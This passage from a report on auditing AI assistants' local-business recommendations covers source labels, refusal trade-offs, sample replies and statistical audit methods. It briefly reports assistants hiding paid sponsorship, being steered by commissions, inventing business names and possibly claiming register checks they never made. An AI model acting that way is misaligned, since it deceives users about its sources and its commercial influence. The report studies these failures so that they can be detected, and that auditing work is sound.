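From a label such as "from reviews only", users can work out what to do next, such as looking up the licence. "78% confident" is less useful because they don't know what the other 22% refers to. Anyone can also check a label by repeating the lookup.

Ibrahim and Zaki argue that assistants can produce these labels from the citations they already collect, which seems too optimistic. A citation shows only that the assistant linked to a page, and Ibrahim and Zaki mention audits in which citations often failed to support the statements next to them. A model could also write "checked against the register" without checking it. It is safer for the app to add the label, and only after software has matched the firm's name and licence number to an entry in the register. The label should include the date, because licences expire.

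Labels have other drawbacks. Users may take "checked against the state licence register" as an endorsement, although a poor plumber can hold a valid licence. Attaching the label to the claim ("licensed, according to the state register") rather than to the firm reduces this risk. Labels also add text, and a list of three firms with four labels each would be tiresome to read on a phone. The assistant could show only the labels that would change what the user does and put the rest behind a link.

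A handyman in an unlicensed trade could not get the reassuring label that an equally good plumber could get in a state with an online register. When a label is missing for this reason, the assistant should say "this trade has no register here" so that the user doesn't read the missing label as a warning.

We also don't yet know whether people would use such labels. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, "Sponsored" labels had little effect on what people chose, and source labels might have little effect too. Still, an accurate label does little harm if people ignore it, whereas a confidence score can mislead people who read it.

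### When to refuse

Ibrahim and Zaki think the honest response for an assistant that can't look anything up is to refuse, at least for doctors and nursing homes, because more than 85% of the names would be fabricated. That figure fits the doctors, but 33% of the nursing homes that gpt-5.6-terra named from memory matched the register.

Whether to refuse depends on how likely a name is to be real, and also on what the user would do without it. Let p be the probability that the name is real, B the benefit of a real name, C the cost of an invented one, and A the value of what the user would do after a refusal. Giving the name is better when

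p × B − (1 − p) × C > A

Suppose first that A is zero. Only 10.8% of the doctors that gpt-5.6-terra named from memory matched the register, so a name is worth giving only if an invented one does less than about an eighth as much harm as a real one does good. Spending a morning trying to reach a doctor who doesn't exist probably does more harm than that. For restaurants, 96% of the names were on Google Maps, so a name is worth giving unless an invented one does more than 24 times as much harm as a real one does good. It probably doesn't, because someone who finds no restaurant at the address can usually walk to another.

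In practice, A is rarely zero. If a refusal leads the user to an official register or a colleague's recommendation, A is positive, which strengthens the case for refusing. But after a refusal, someone locked out at midnight may call the first locksmith in a list full of fake listings, or ask another assistant that guesses more freely. In that case, A is small or even negative, and an imperfect recommendation may be safer than refusing.

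A refusal is hardest to defend when the assistant could have searched. If it can find doctors who are real, licensed and taking patients, refusing to name one "because this is a personal decision" protects nobody, since the user still makes the decision but with less information.

An assistant without a search tool can decline to give names and still help. It could say, "I can't look anything up here, so any names I gave you might be invented. Your state's licensing board lists plumbers, and it's worth asking for the full price before anyone comes." This avoids made-up names and sends the user to a better source than they might find alone.

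### Two replies about a leaking pipe

Suppose that the person with the leaking pipe asks who to call, and the assistant has found plumbers A, B and C, whose scores were nearly level once the calculation allowed for biased reviews. An overconfident reply might be:

> Plumber A is the best in town, with a perfect 5.0 rating! They're fast, honest and fairly priced, and they'll have your leak fixed tonight. Plumbers B and C are also excellent, so you can't go wrong.

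A better one would be:

> If water is still running, I'd close the main valve first. If you rent, I'd call your landlord before hiring anyone. I'd try Plumber B or Plumber C. I can't separate them by their reviews, since B has 4.7 stars from 400 reviews and C has 4.8 from 40. Plumber A has 5.0, but from only eight. All three have active licences in the state register, which I checked just now. B's website lists a 24-hour number, but I can't tell whether anyone is free tonight. It's worth asking for the total price before they send someone. I've assumed you need help today. If it can wait, I'd get two or three quotes.

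In the first reply, the assistant calls a firm "the best plumber in town" on the basis of eight reviews. In the second, it gives each firm's review count and says it can't tell whether B or C is better, but it still makes a recommendation.

"Honest and fairly priced" is the least reliable part of the first reply. It has no source, and even A's eight customers may not know whether they paid for unnecessary work. In the second reply, the assistant tells the user to ask for the total price instead of describing anyone's character. Asking gives the user some protection whether or not the plumber is honest.

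In the first reply, the assistant also promises a repair tonight, though it can't know whether one will happen. In the second, it attributes the 24-hour number to B's own website and says what the website can't show. It cites the register only for the licences, so the user has no reason to think the state has approved the quality of the work.

Both replies assume that the person needs help today, but only the second states this assumption, so the user can easily correct it. The second reply also uses one conditional sentence to cover the possibility that the user rents, and it names businesses without first making someone with a wet floor answer questions. The first reply's "You can't go wrong" discourages the user from checking anything.

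The better reply is about three times as long, which is a drawback in an emergency. If the user says water is coming through the ceiling, the assistant should begin with "Close the main valve, then call B, and try C if nobody answers", followed by the two phone numbers. It can give the review counts and the advice about quotes after the user has called someone.

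## How to audit an assistant's business recommendations

An auditor can test an assistant's recommendations by asking it many questions and checking the answers against outside records. This can catch errors that careful wording doesn't prevent, such as recommending a plumber who retired last year. It can show whether the plumbers the assistant names are real, open, licensed and better rated than others nearby, but not whether the assistant found the best plumber in town.

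The auditor could work in this order:

1. Fix the questions and the analysis plan before collecting any answers.
2. Vary the wording, the place and the kind of user.
3. Record the date, the model and whether it could search.
4. Ask each question several times.
5. Extract the business names from the answers.
6. Match the names to a reference list of local businesses.
7. Check a sample of the extracted names and matches by hand.
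8. Calculate the scores.

The first step, fixing the questions in advance, stops an auditor from trying fifty questions and reporting only the ten with the worst answers. Ibrahim and Zaki recorded a hash of their questions, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. An auditor who publishes only the hash at first can keep the questions secret until the answers are in, so developers can't prepare for them, and can still prove later that the questions didn't change.

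### Choosing the questions

The questions should resemble what people type. Pitenin wrote requests of several sentences, with details such as the user's age and length of stay. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) instead used 117 product questions from logs of real chatbot conversations, with a median length of eight words. An assistant has to guess much more from "good plumber in Tulsa" than from a paragraph, so an audit that uses only long questions could make the assistant look better than it is. The logs are biased towards users interested in technology, and the researchers removed questions that mentioned a place, so an auditor of local recommendations could reuse the wording and add places.

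Changing one detail about the user at a time, such as the budget, makes it clear what caused a difference in the answers. Leaving out all details about the user can also affect the result. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of brand recommendations, found that models favoured popular brands less when given a description of the user. The effect appeared with all three descriptions tested and was significant for two.

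### The app and the API

Many auditors use a company's API, its interface for software developers, because it lets them choose the model and send thousands of questions, but most users see the app. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to the app and then, almost immediately, to the API. On average, the websites displayed by the two overlapped by only 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini.

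Some of that difference is ordinary variation. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, repeated questions within a day and found that the cited websites overlapped by 23% for ChatGPT and 51% for Gemini. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Gemini's app and API do behave differently.

An auditor can't simply correct for differences between the app and the API. In *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), which covers health questions, several of these differences reversed direction from one GPT version to the next. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports a similar problem with test scores. A reasonable compromise is to ask the API all the questions, ask the app a random sample of them, and report both sets of results.

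To test the app, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used a new browser profile for each question and connected through home internet addresses in one country. Using new profiles removes the effects of earlier conversations but makes the test less like ordinary use, since many people have chat histories and saved preferences.

The auditor should also record search limits. Pitenin allowed Claude two searches per answer to save money, and Claude used both in 97.6% of its runs, so it might have found other restaurants if it had been allowed more searches. Pitenin's main conclusions held without Claude's data.

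### How often to repeat a question

Jack and colleagues compared the lists returned for reworded requests using *Jaccard overlap*, the number of names two lists share divided by the number of different names across both. Two lists of five that share three names contain seven different names, so they score 3/7, or 0.43.

When Pitenin repeated identical questions, the average overlap ranged from 0.22 for Claude to 0.45 for Gemini, or about two or three shared names in lists of five. Answers two weeks apart were about as similar as answers from the same week, so most of the variation was random. Over longer periods, the answers may really change. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* cites an audit in which the pages behind Google's AI Overviews overlapped by only 18% after two months, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results.

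Low overlap isn't necessarily a fault, and an assistant could get high overlap by naming the same closed business every time. The audit also needs a rule for empty lists. Schulte and colleagues score a pair of lists as 0 if only one is empty and leave the pair out if both are.

The number of repeats depends on what the auditor wants to know. Suppose the question is how often an assistant names one particular plumber. If the true share is p, the standard error after n answers is

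standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Schulte and colleagues recommend running each question at least seven times, because that brought the standard error for a brand below 0.10 in their data. But by the standard error formula, a plumber whom the assistant names half the time needs 25 runs to reach 0.10. Seven runs are enough only for businesses that the assistant names almost always or almost never.

An auditor who wants to compare questions with one another can use a rule from Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*. Let V be the variance between questions and R the variance between repeats of the same question. The reliability of an average over n runs is V/(V + R/n), the share of its variation that reflects real differences between questions. Setting this to 0.8 gives

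n = 4R/V

Auditors can get R and V from a small pilot. For 250 different questions about brands, Żatuchin found that one or two runs were enough. For five versions of a single question about gifts, reliability after five runs was 0.27, with an interval from 0 to 0.52, which is too uncertain to show how many runs are needed.

However, repeating the same questions can't replace asking new ones. Asking an assistant for a plumber in Denver fifty times reveals little about which plumbers it recommends in Tulsa. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), which concerns tests of AI-written code, recommends running each problem two or three times in a pilot, then spending the remaining money on new problems unless the pilot shows that more repeats are worthwhile.

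### Calculating the scores

Suppose an auditor has a list of 250 open plumbers in a city, along with some that have closed, and an assistant's answers contain 400 recommendations.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate | Recommended names on the reference list / all recommended names | 340/400 = 85% |
| Share still open | Matched names confirmed open / matched names checked | 323/340 = 95% |
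| Share licensed | Matched names with an active licence / matched names that need one | 306/340 = 90% |
| Quality above the local average | Mean rating of recommended businesses − mean rating of comparable local businesses | 4.6 − 4.4 = +0.2 stars |
| Visibility above the local average | Median review count of recommended businesses / median for comparable local businesses | 180/60 = 3 times |
| Never-recommended rate | Open businesses on the list that the assistant never named / all open businesses on the list | 205/250 = 82% |
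| Sponsor effect | Share of answers naming a business when it is the sponsor − share when a rival is | 35% − 20% = 15 points |
| Jaccard overlap | Names on both lists / names on at least one | 3/7 = 0.43 |

The list should keep closed businesses and mark them as closed. Otherwise, a plumber who retired last year will look like an invention.

"Comparable" businesses are those that could have met the request. *The Popular Get More Popular* proposes comparing recommended products with an independent inventory of products that have similar prices and specifications. For an emergency plumbing repair, the equivalent inventory would list plumbers who serve the district and take urgent jobs.

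An auditor needs more than one score. An assistant that always names the same three famous firms could get perfect scores for matching, opening and licensing. One that answers only the easy questions could also do well, so the auditor should report how often the assistant recommended no business.

### Errors in matching and judging

A business may appear as "Joe's Plumbing" in an answer and "Joseph Smith Plumbing LLC" in a register. Auditors usually use software to match such names, and the matching rules can determine the result of the audit. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, had four models recommend films, toys and Yelp businesses. Changing the matching rule changed the share of recommended toys counted as missing from the catalogue by more than a factor of ten. On a sample that a person had checked, one common rule matched 93.8% of the recommended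 toys to the catalogue, while the person matched 48.9%. The rule accepted any entry whose words all appeared in the recommended name, so it would match an invented "Denver Discount Plumbing and Heating" to a real "Denver Plumbing".

Ravikumar recommends choosing the rule whose overall match rate is closest to a person's. For Yelp businesses, the common rule's match rate was 5 points too high, while exact matching's was 18.8 points too low. The best rule depends on the list, so each auditor has to test the rules on their own data.

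The hand check also allows a correction. If the software recognises a share s of the real businesses and wrongly matches a share f of the invented ones, then

true match rate = (observed match rate − f) / (s − f)

With s = 0.90 and f = 0.05, the correction changes an observed rate of 80% to 88%. It requires many checked names. Ravikumar had only three checked films from outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected fabrication rates for films came out below zero.

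Matching errors can also lead an auditor to infer false causes. In Pitenin's first analysis, a Foursquare listing seemed to help restaurants get recommended, with an odds ratio of 1.70. After Pitenin corrected the matching, the ratio was 0.84 and not significant. The original matching had made more errors with restaurants that weren't on Foursquare, which distorted the comparison.

Another of Pitenin's results came from how the list was built. The lookup that added the last 70 restaurants didn't request opening hours, so restaurants without listed hours seemed more likely to get recommended. To avoid this, an auditor should collect the same details in the same way for every business.

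Auditors often use another model as a judge to classify answers, which adds another source of error. When Maier and colleagues first repeated the experiment with sponsored flights, they got a sponsored rate of 4.7%, while the original results implied about 65%. They had limited the judge to 64 tokens (pieces of words), and it used them all on hidden reasoning and returned no verdict, so the program recorded every answer as "unclear".

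In another error, the judge's input included the tested model's private reasoning, which repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from its instructions, and the judge counted this as disclosure to the user. The measured rate of hidden sponsorship was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study. Even after Maier and colleagues fixed these problems, three judges produced sponsored rates of 47%, 65% and 71% for the same replies. An auditor who switches judges between two audits could mistake the resulting difference for a change in the assistant.

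Żatuchin corrected the first version of *The Dice Roll Method* because artificial test data had replaced the real data behind some results. One test had also counted how often the word "Research" appeared in each answer. Żatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, which uses the method in a commercial product, but the published correction explains the errors in detail and withdraws the affected advice.

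An auditor can catch many such faults by first running the software on made-up answers with known contents. These could include 20 real plumbers, 20 invented ones, 20 that have closed and 20 real ones under nicknames. If the software doesn't report exactly 20 invented plumbers, something needs fixing. The auditor should also count blank and "unclear" results separately, not as a "no".

### What can stand in for ground truth

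Each substitute for ground truth covers only part of what makes a business good.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Official registers | Existence, licence and discipline | They reveal little about the work, and the assistant may have used the same register to choose |
| Inspections | Conditions on one day, such as kitchen hygiene | They can be old and don't cover taste or service |
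| Surveys of verified customers | Punctuality, manners and whether the problem went away | Customers can't judge whether the work was necessary, and few may reply |
| Undercover requests for quotes | Prices for the same job at different firms | The bill can be higher than the quote |
| Undercover purchases | Whether a firm fixes a known fault and charges fairly | They are expensive and show one worker on one day |

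Consumers' Checkbook, a US non-profit that rates local services, combines several of these. It takes no advertising or referral fees from the businesses it rates. According to its *How We Gather (and How to Interpret) Our Data*, it surveys mainly its own subscribers and some randomly selected consumers. It includes a firm only if at least 10 customers have rated it, and publishes the percentage who called the firm "superior" rather than "adequate" or "inferior".

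It also warns readers not to give much weight to small differences. When two firms' scores average 50% "superior", the gap between them should be at least 45 percentage points to carry much weight if each has 10 ratings, 26 points if each has 30, and 13 points if each has 120. A firm can be listed with ten ratings, but that is rarely enough to rank it. The ratings can also be old, since the surveys go back to January 2012.

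To compare prices, Consumers' Checkbook has undercover shoppers request quotes for up to five jobs. Its computer-repair ratings convert these quotes into the amount a customer might pay for work that would cost $100 at the average firm. Checkbook's researchers also gather complaint data from regulators, according to Consumer Reports (2013). These methods avoid many problems with online reviews, but a quote doesn't show whether the firm will do unnecessary work.

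An auditor could use undercover purchases to test whether the plumbers an assistant recommends are more honest than others. An expert could fit a tap with a worn washer, and the auditor could hire some recommended plumbers and others chosen at random to fix it. The expert would then inspect each repair and bill. Because the expert knows what was wrong with the tap, they can spot unnecessary work that an ordinary customer would miss. With 30 jobs in each group and an average of 50% honest repairs, Checkbook's guide implies that the groups would have to differ by about 26 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. At $200 a job, the 60 jobs would cost $12,000, so this test is realistic only for a few trades and cities.

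The most convincing evidence is evidence the assistant could not have read, such as unpublished results from undercover checks. The Medicare star ratings used in the nursing-home audit are weaker evidence because they are public.

### Looking for fraud

An auditor can adapt the methods of fraud researchers to test whether an assistant favours businesses that cheat. For example, the auditor can compare ratings on a site where anyone can post a review with ratings on a site that accepts only verified customers, as Mayzlin and colleagues did for hotels. If the open site's ratings exceed the verified site's by more for recommended businesses than for others in the same city, the assistant may be rewarding bought reviews.

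Another method is to watch the online groups where businesses seek fake reviews, as He and colleagues did for Amazon sellers. The auditor would ask the assistant the same questions before and after a firm bought reviews. Suppose the firm's share of answers rises from 10% to 16%, while the share for similar firms that bought none rises from 10% to 11%. The extra five points estimate how much the reviews raised the firm's share, provided the firm didn't also start advertising more.

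The auditor can also phone recommended businesses and ask for their legal name, address and licence number. A call centre can invent these details, so the auditor has to check them against a register.

The last method needs patience. The auditor saves the assistant's answers and checks months later which of the businesses a platform has removed for fraud:

fraud exposure = recommendations of businesses later removed for fraud / all recommendations

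An auditor can measure what share of the listings an assistant recommended were later removed by the platform for fraud. If that share is 1% and the platform removed 2% of all local listings for fraud, the assistant did better than picking listings at random. The measure misses frauds that nobody caught. Outsiders often can't tell why a listing disappeared, so a retired plumber could look like a fraud unless the platform disclosed its reasons.

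### Changing only the sponsor

To test for paid influence, an auditor should run each request twice, once with Plumber A named as the sponsor in the assistant's instructions and once with Plumber B. Everything else, including the user, prices, ratings and list order, should stay the same. The sponsor effect for A is the difference between how often the assistant recommends A when A is the sponsor and how often it does when B is.

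Swapping the sponsor matters because a model may prefer a business for reasons other than sponsorship, as with the known skincare brand in Chu and Hou's experiment. If such a brand were always the sponsor, an auditor would mistake the effect of its fame for paid influence. Choosing sponsors at random, as Wu and colleagues did, also prevents this mistake.

Pairs also make it easy to test whether chance explains the result. The exact McNemar test ignores pairs in which the choice stayed the same and compares the number of changes towards the sponsor with the number away from it. If sponsorship has no effect, both directions are equally likely. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) used this test on a simulated travel agency. In one set of 270 pairs, simulated travellers accepted eight offers after a sales message written with commission in mind that they rejected after a plain description, and no decision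 changed the other way. The probability of eight changes in the same direction by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.8%.

In Liu's main result, from another model, commissions steered an extra 7.7 recommendations per 100 paired sessions. The rate is probably lower for ordinary bookings, because Liu chose offers that travellers were close to accepting or rejecting. The two messages also differed in style, so enthusiastic language may have had an effect with or without a commission. Swapping the sponsor avoids this problem because the assistant has a sponsor to promote in both runs.

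The test should include some requests for which the sponsor is the best choice, as Li's did, so that the auditor doesn't count every sponsored recommendation as a fault. It should also cover the whole conversation, since the assistant can steer the user with a biased question before it names any business.

Outsiders usually can't change an assistant's instructions, but they can ask it the same questions before and after a company announces a partnership, then compare the businesses that joined with similar ones that didn't. This gives weaker evidence than changing the instructions, because a plumber who joins may also improve their website in the same month.

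### How many names to check

If an auditor checks 300 independent names and finds no fabrications, the true fabrication rate is probably below 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For any audit of independent names that finds no fabrications, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by the number of names checked.

Repeated names weaken this result. Suppose the 300 names are really 60 businesses that each appear five times. Checking the same plumber five times provides no more evidence than checking once, so the limit rises to about 5%. More generally, if each group has m names and the correlation within groups is ρ, the effective number of names is

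effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 names are worth 100 independent ones, and the limit is about 3%.

Different names can be related too, for example if they all come from answers about one city. Ibrahim and Zaki allowed for this by resampling whole metropolitan areas instead of single recommendations when they calculated their intervals. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend mixed models, which explicitly estimate the variation between questions.

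A good overall result may also hide a problem in small towns. If only 30 of the 300 names come from small towns and the audit finds no fabrications among them, the fabrication rate there could still be almost 10%.

### Who could run an audit

Putting 100 questions to four assistants seven times each would cost about $220, at the 8 cents per search-backed answer that Ibrahim and Zaki paid. A university, newspaper or consumer organisation could afford that, but building the reference list and checking names by hand would take much longer than asking the questions.

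Companies that sell AI-visibility services already run such tests, but they have a conflict of interest. Publishing the plan and data, as Pitenin did, reduces that conflict but doesn't remove it. Consumers' Checkbook would be well placed to audit assistants in the cities it covers, since it already has customer ratings and prices collected by undercover shoppers, and it takes no money from the businesses it rates.

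Outsiders don't need permission to check whether businesses are real, open and licensed, but they need the assistant's developer to help with other questions. The developer would have to reveal the model version and the businesses that the search returned, so that auditors could see whether the search missed a good plumber or the model passed over one. To test for paid influence, auditors would need to run the assistant with different sponsors. *Challenges of Auditing* argues that regulators should require developers of consumer health assistants to let researchers test them at scale under the conditions that consumers experience. The same access would help researchers audit recommendations of local businesses.

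According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. The designation subjects ChatGPT to independent audits and gives researchers a right to request data about risks to the public, including consumers. Liu points out that the Act bans designs that distort people's choices but doesn't specify how to test for them. Regulators could fill that gap by requiring paired sponsor tests, which the company could run under an independent auditor's supervision without making its contracts public.
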